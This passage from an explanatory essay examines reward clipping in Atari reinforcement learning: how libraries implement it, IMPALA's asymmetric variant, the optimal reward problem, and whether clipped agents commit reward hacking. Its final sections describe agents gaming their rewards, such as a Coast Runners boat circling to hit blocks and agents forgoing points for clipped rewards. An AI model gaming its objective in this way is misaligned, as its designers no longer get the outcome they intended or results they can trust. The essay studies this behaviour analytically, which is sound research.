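The table shows that clipping is common and convenient. It doesn't show that clipping is harmless, because programmers who accept a default may not have tested the alternative.

Reward clipping has a known origin and a stated reason, but a default can stay in use even when no record explains why it was introduced. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces the origins of PPO's Atari wrappers, including one that presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. The post reports that a search found no publication explaining this wrapper and that, based on informal conversations, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from. Stable-Baselines3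 still applies it.

### Taking the sign or cutting at 1

Clipping also works differently across libraries. Stable-Baselines3 and EnvPool replace each reward with its sign, and so does RLlib, according to a reply in the user-forum thread *PPO.train incorrect result*. The Farama Foundation's parallel tool limits rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The two rules give different results only for nonzero rewards between −1 and 1, but that difference can give an agent opposite goals.

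Suppose an agent can either quit immediately for a reward of zero or go to a goal that gives a reward of 1, with 0.01 deducted for each of the 50 steps before it. Going to the goal gives a total of 0.5, so the agent should go. Clipping rewards to the range −1 to 1 changes nothing, since they are all within it already. Replacing each reward with its sign turns every deduction into −1 and the total into −49, so the agent should quit.

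In other tasks, taking the reward's sign is more useful than cutting it off at 1. The A2C agents in Luo's Catch experiment couldn't learn from tiny rewards. Taking the sign would turn those rewards back into 1 or −1, whereas cutting at 1 would leave them unchanged.

The difference between clipping at 1 and taking the sign also matters when a programmer rescales the points first. Dividing Ms. Pac-Man's points by 1,600 turns a 10-point pellet into about 0.006 and the most valuable ghost into 1. Clipping leaves both values unchanged, so the agent can still tell them apart, but taking the sign turns both into 1.

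Gymnasium's separate clipping wrapper, in Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.transform_reward*, also clips rewards, but the programmer has to choose the limits and can set just one. Setting only an upper limit of 1 shrinks large gains but leaves large losses at full size. In a game with both, an agent trained this way could become far too cautious.

### Rewards that arrive in the same step

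Several rewards may arrive during the four frames between an agent's decisions. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, one wrapper adds up the rewards from the four frames, and a later wrapper takes the sign of the total. Two 10-point pellets eaten within one step give a reward of 1 instead of 2. If the agent eats them in consecutive steps, it receives 1 each time, which totals 1.99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

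Clipping makes the agent maximise the number of steps in which it gains points, minus the number in which it loses them, with later steps counting for less. This isn't exactly the number of rewards, because rewards within a step are added before they are clipped. A gain of 100 points and a loss of 50 count as +1 if they fall in the same step, but cancel out if they fall in separate steps. Clipping before adding would count each reward separately.

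The effect of clipping grows with the number of frames per step. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, two frame-skipping programs run one after the other, so each step lasts 16 frames. The agent can receive at most 3.75 positive rewards per second, compared with 15 in the usual setup. In Breakout, a ball trapped above the wall may break several bricks in one such step, but the agent would receive a total reward of only 1. This weakens its incentive to dig a tunnel.

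### Clipping that favours gains

Ordinary clipping treats gains and losses alike. The researchers who developed IMPALA deliberately gave gains more weight when they trained a single agent on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab. *IMPALA* (2018) calls the method "Optimistic Asymmetric Clipping" and defines it as

training reward = 0.3 × min(tanh(r), 0) + 5 × max(tanh(r), 0)

The function tanh is a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The first term applies only to losses and is never below −0.3, and the second applies only to gains and is at most 5.

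| Size of the reward, in points | Training reward for a gain | Training reward for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 3.81 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 5.00 | −0.30 |

A gain thus counts almost 17 times as much as a loss of the same size. Suppose an action either wins or loses a point. By the score, it is better than doing nothing only if it wins more than half the time, but under this formula it needs to win only more than about 6% of the time. The formula can therefore change the goal even when all rewards have the same size, a case in which ordinary clipping leaves the goal unchanged.

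This optimism could help in games where agents learn to do nothing because they encounter losses long before gains. In the earlier Pitfall! example, the rewards on a route with one 2,000-point treasure and two 1-point losses totaled −1 after ordinary clipping. With the asymmetric formula, the total is about +4.5, so the agent would take the route.

An agent trained with the asymmetric formula may accept too many losses. If it gains a point 10 times and loses one 60 times, its score is −50, but its training reward is about +24. On one language task in DeepMind Lab, agents trained only on that task averaged −49.9, far below the −5.9 of random play. The formula may have contributed if these agents learned with it, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agent trained on all 30 tasks scored 66.8 on the same task.

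*IMPALA* used ordinary clipping to between −1 and 1 when an agent learned a single DeepMind Lab task.

### The stated problem and the one the agent faces

Castro objects to clipping mainly because it adds to the mismatch between the task researchers describe and the one they test on, and less because of lost points. Researchers usually define learning algorithms for a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that specifies its states, actions, starting positions, rewards and the effects of each action. They then test the algorithms on Atari, where wrappers change most of these. Castro argues that researchers should state how the description corresponds to the code, because otherwise it is hard to know whether an algorithm will work on other problems.

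One of his examples is clipping, which makes rewards of 1 and 1,000 look alike to the agent. He concludes that the rewards are partially observable. Researchers normally use this term for states, as when a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

Clipping can be described as hiding the size of rewards from the agent, or as giving it a different game, in which it observes its rewards perfectly but every gain is worth 1. The second description fits better, because the agent learns to maximise only the clipped rewards. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. If information is missing, an agent with a better memory might recover some of it, for example by reading the score on the screen. If the reward itself has changed, knowing the score wouldn't help, because the agent isn't trained to increase it.

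When an agent trains on clipped rewards, a proof that its algorithm finds the best policy would apply to those rewards, not to the game score in the results table.

Castro recommends that researchers publish their code and list their settings and library versions, and he doesn't ask them to stop clipping. He measured how DQN's results change with frame skipping, the set of available actions and the treatment of lost lives, but he didn't test clipping. His argument is therefore about what Atari results mean and doesn't show how much clipping affects them.

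### Reasons to keep clipping

Clipping makes new results easier to compare with old ones. If a new agent learns from full rewards and the older agent learned from clipped ones, the difference in rewards may explain any difference in their scores, as in the comparison between R2D2 and Ape-X DQN. Researchers may keep other techniques to match earlier work, too. The implementation in the 2022 post on PPO includes a limit on changes to the critic's estimates in order to reproduce earlier results faithfully, even though one study had found no benefit from the limit and another had found that it hurt performance.

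Clipping also takes only one line of code and has no settings to tune, whereas Pop-Art requires choosing a rate for updating its statistics and limits on the spread. Clipping outscored Pop-Art in the 2019 comparison by Hessel and colleagues, and Sullivan and colleagues found no clear improvement over clipping in experiments that took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Other parts of an agent may also depend on clipped rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* adds a bonus to the agent's reward and scales it by the average size of the clipped rewards in each batch. Clipped rewards are all −1, 0 or +1, so this average is the fraction of steps with a nonzero reward. If 20 steps in 1,000 have one, the average is 0.02, whether each reward was worth 10 points or 10,000. With full rewards, the same formula would make the bonus 1,000 times as large for the 10,000-point rewards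 as for the 10-point ones, so a researcher who removed clipping might also have to redesign the bonus.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in 2026, is more critical of clipping than current practice would suggest. It warns about clipped rewards and presents Pop-Art as a way to learn consistently across very different reward scales without clipping. That is too optimistic as a general claim, because Pop-Art failed in some Atari games and on Catch. In economics, however, the size of a reward may be what matters most. An agent that sets prices, for example, would learn from clipped profits to prefer two sales that each earn $1 to one sale that earns $1,000.

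## Why a clipped reward can earn a higher score, and whether this is reward hacking

Agents trained on clipped rewards often outscore agents trained on full rewards, as they did overall in the 2019 comparison of A2C agents, even though clipping can in theory replace the best policy with a poor one. The theory concerns the best policy under each reward, which real agents rarely find, so an agent that has learned well from clipped rewards can outscore one that has learned badly from full rewards.

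### The optimal reward problem

Before DQN, researchers had asked whether an agent should learn from the same reward that its designer cares about. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward used to evaluate an agent's behaviour from the reward used to guide it. On Atari, designers evaluate the agent by its game score and guide it with the training reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the guiding reward that makes a given agent do best on the evaluating reward.

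Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the idea. Suppose a designer has an agent, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments. The designer lets the agent learn from each reward r and measures the result with a fitness function F, which in a game could be the score. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens while the agent learns from r, and E is the average over environments. The learning period counts too, so a reward can be optimal because it makes the agent learn faster.

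In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent spent 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 each time it ate. Drinking added nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and many did better than the best reward based on eating alone. All of these penalised thirst, although thirst didn't count towards fitness. The penalty had to be the right size, because some rewards led the agent to put so much effort into avoiding thirst that it didn't eat often enough.

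In theory, the agent's learning algorithm would eventually find the best policy from a reward given only for eating. The thirst penalty helped the agent find a good policy within its lifetime.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's abilities directly. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, all actions looked equally good and the bird moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in its current position, which made it search systematically.

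The added reward didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, or one that planned at least eight steps ahead and could always find a route to the worm. It helped greatly at the planning depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further.

In a second experiment, the bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it. The table converts the published averages into worms eaten in 200,000 steps.

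| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | About 1,200 |
| Learns from a reward for worms only | About 2 |
| Learns from the best combined reward | About 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | About 23,100 |

The second bird learned from exactly the reward its designers cared about but did far worse than random play. The last bird did best because it had a better model of the world.

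These results show that a limited agent can benefit from a reward other than its designer's, but not that clipping produces such a reward. Singh and Sorg searched for rewards that suited a particular agent, whereas Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that one step size would work in many games. In the grid with food and water, only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped, so a change made for some other reason could easily have hurt performance.

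### A case in which clipping helps

Suppose a player has to choose between two paths. On the first, she destroys a mothership for 100 points and the game ends. On the second, she shoots 20 enemies, one per step, for 10 points each. The second path scores higher, 200 points to 100.

An agent that counts only the next five steps expects 100 points from destroying the mothership and 50 from shooting the enemies, so it destroys the mothership. With clipped rewards, it expects 1 and 5, so it shoots the enemies and ends up scoring twice as much. Clipping hides how valuable the mothership is, which happens to compensate for the agent's short horizon.

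The advantage depends on both the agent and the game:

| Mothership's value | Steps the agent counts | Score with full rewards | Score with clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| 500 | 20 | 500 | 200 |

An agent that counts all 20 steps chooses correctly without clipping, so clipping gives it no advantage. If the mothership is worth 500 points, clipping lowers the agent's score by 300 points at either horizon.

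### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The example follows the explanation that van Hasselt and colleagues gave, but didn't test, for the clipped agent's higher score in Time Pilot.

The 2019 study by Hessel and colleagues suggests that a short horizon isn't the whole explanation, because clipping still led to higher scores when the agents learned their own discount factors. However, some of the horizons they learned may have been too short.

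The same study gives a simple example of agents doing better when trained on a goal that differs from the real one. On the chain of nine positions described earlier, agents did best with a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9. They did worse with higher values, even though higher values come closer to the undiscounted goal. An agent that started at 0.95 and could adjust its discount factor lowered it and did as well as agents with the best fixed value.

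The best-tested explanation is that clipping steadies learning by limiting the size of updates. Pop-Art's large gains over unnormalised full rewards support this explanation. But clipping still beat Pop-Art in the 2019 study, so Hessel and colleagues suspect that clipping does more than control the size of updates. They suggest that maximising the frequency of rewards is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games, and that the resulting behaviour may make learning easier.

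Clipping could raise an agent's score by making feedback more even. It gives small rewards that are already frequent a larger share of the total, which can make small improvements easier to detect. Suppose an agent eats 50 pellets per game, worth 10 points each, and in one game out of ten also catches a 1,600-point ghost by luck. Clipping could make it easier to detect that a policy that eats 55 pellets is slightly better.

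The better policy averages 50 more points per game in the game score. But the lucky ghosts give the scores a standard deviation of 480 points, so the agent would have to play each policy more than 700 times before the difference was twice its standard error. With clipped rewards, the better policy earns 5 more per game and the standard deviation is only 0.3, so one game with each policy is enough.

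Pop-Art can't provide this benefit because it divides the difference and the noise by the same number. This might explain some of clipping's lead. But a clipped agent has little reason to learn to catch ghosts on purpose. Dann and Thangarajah's experiments support the idea that large rewards can make small ones harder to learn from, but don't show that this is why clipping does well in ordinary Atari games.

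Hessel and colleagues also conjecture that clipping may change an agent's exploration and attitude to risk, but they leave both questions to future research.

A large reward early in training could make an agent repeat whatever earned it and stop trying other actions. If the programmer neither clips nor normalises the rewards, the reward for a 1,600-point ghost can outweigh A2C's small bonus for varying actions. Clipping that reward to 1 keeps the bonus large enough to matter. But clipping can make exploration worse, as Toromanoff and colleagues suspected it did in Kangaroo.

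Singh and colleagues showed that changing the reward can help an agent explore. In one of their experiments, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward also encouraged the agent to open boxes, so the agent already knew how when the food appeared. However, they found this reward by searching through 54,000 candidates, so their result provides little evidence about clipping.

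Clipping also makes agents undervalue rare, large gains, which could help if pursuing them is dangerous. Suppose Ms. Pac-Man often loses a life when she chases a ghost, but most of the points she would have earned with that life lie beyond the agent's horizon. An agent trained on full rewards would then chase ghosts too often, and clipping would make it more cautious. In this case, the explanations based on risk and on short horizons are hard to separate.

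Researchers could test the effect of caution with an agent that learns the whole distribution of outcomes from full rewards, as Lindenberg and colleagues' agent does. They could make it choose more or less cautiously without changing the rewards it learns from. If caution alone raised its scores as much as clipping does, attitude to risk would be a likely explanation for the higher scores under clipping.

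### When better learning lowers the score

Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit of a separate training reward to shrink as agents become less limited. With unlimited ability, an agent would do best by pursuing the designer's own goal.

Training on a clipped reward can also lower an agent's score. In the pellet game, an untrained agent that chooses a path at random scores 115 points on average. Once it has learned to maximise its clipped reward, it always eats the pellets and scores 30.

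Bowling may be a real example. The clipped Double DQN agent scored far more than Ape-X DQN, a later and generally stronger agent that also learned from clipped rewards. Knocking down pins one at a time takes skill, so a better learner could end up with a lower score. But the two studies' scores aren't strictly comparable, because they report different scores for random play.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that if a reward differs slightly from what the designer wants, a very good algorithm may exploit the difference in ways a weaker one would miss. Specifying the right reward can therefore become more important as algorithms improve.

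### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually means that an agent earns a high reward in training without doing what its designer wants. An agent that eats pellets instead of a more valuable ghost seems to fit this definition, because it gets more clipped reward but a lower score.

The argument against calling this reward hacking is that "hacking" suggests the agent found a flaw its designers had missed. Mnih and colleagues already knew that clipping hides the size of rewards, so on this view clipping was a deliberate simplification, and the agent did what they trained it to do.

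Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that doesn't depend on what the designers knew. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In the pellet game, let J₁ be the score, J₂ the clipped return, π the pellet path and π′ the ghost path. The score favours the ghost, 200 to 30, and the clipped return favours the pellets, 3 to 1, so the two rewards are hackable.

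One of Skalse and colleagues' examples closely resembles clipping. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each room. The robot therefore prefers cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, to cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3. If the kitchen is worth only 2, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal, and the rewards are unhackable.

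Even this case is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 40% of the time. Its simplified reward averages 1.4, more than the 1 it would get for cleaning the kitchen, but its work is worth an average of 1.6, less than the kitchen's 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them rates all policies equally.

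Skalse and colleagues define hackability so strictly that almost any simplified reward is hackable, whether or not it causes problems in practice. Even discounting would fail the same kind of comparison, because some policies rank differently under the discounted score than under the undiscounted one. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and stress that a hackable reward doesn't necessarily lead to hacking.

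Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition with a threshold for how bad the result must be. They compare the agent with a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. The training reward must be positively correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the training reward leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as

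J(best policy under the training reward) < J(base policy)

where J is the expected return under the true reward.

Suppose the base policy in the pellet game chooses a path at random, and both paths begin with six steps that earn nothing. Over all its steps, the clipped and full rewards have a correlation of about 0.5. The base policy averages 115 points, while the best policy under clipping, which eats the pellets, earns 30, so this is reward hacking. But if the base policy is a weak one that gets caught after one pellet and scores 10, the same pellet-eating policy improves on it, so this isn't reward hacking.

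If the base policy is random play, most clipped Atari agents clearly improve on it. Ape-X DQN in Bowling is a possible exception because it scored lower than random play. To call this reward hacking, one would also have to show that the best policy under clipping scores that badly, and that the agent hadn't just learned poorly.

Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". If the intended outcome is a high score, an agent that gives up a valuable ghost for a few pellets fits this definition, even though its designers knew the risk. But they also describe such agents as exploiting a loophole, which is a poor description of an agent that only collects the rewards its designers chose to give it.

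They add that when researchers use Atari to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent uses a loophole, because the aim is to see how well the algorithm achieves its objective. By this standard, an agent trained on clipped reward succeeds if it earns a lot of clipped reward. But researchers publish the full game score instead, so a low score may reflect a good algorithm with the wrong objective.

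Whether this is reward hacking depends on the game. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent outscored the Pop-Art agent, so there is no poor result to explain. An agent that avoids strikes in Bowling to collect more clipped rewards is a much better example of specification gaming. Clipping itself is better described as a known misspecification, since designers replace the score with a simpler reward and accept that the two may conflict.

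### Two different gaps

Clipping makes the training reward differ from the game score. The game score can also be a poor measure of how well an agent plays, but clipping doesn't demonstrate this. One example is an agent refusing to serve in Tennis. Learning from full rewards wouldn't prevent that, because each lost point appears to count as −1 with or without clipping.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. An agent could do this without any clipping, because the reward for hitting blocks is a poor measure of racing well.

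The two gaps can also have opposite effects. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored higher, but a player who cares about reaching new levels might think the Pop-Art agent played better.
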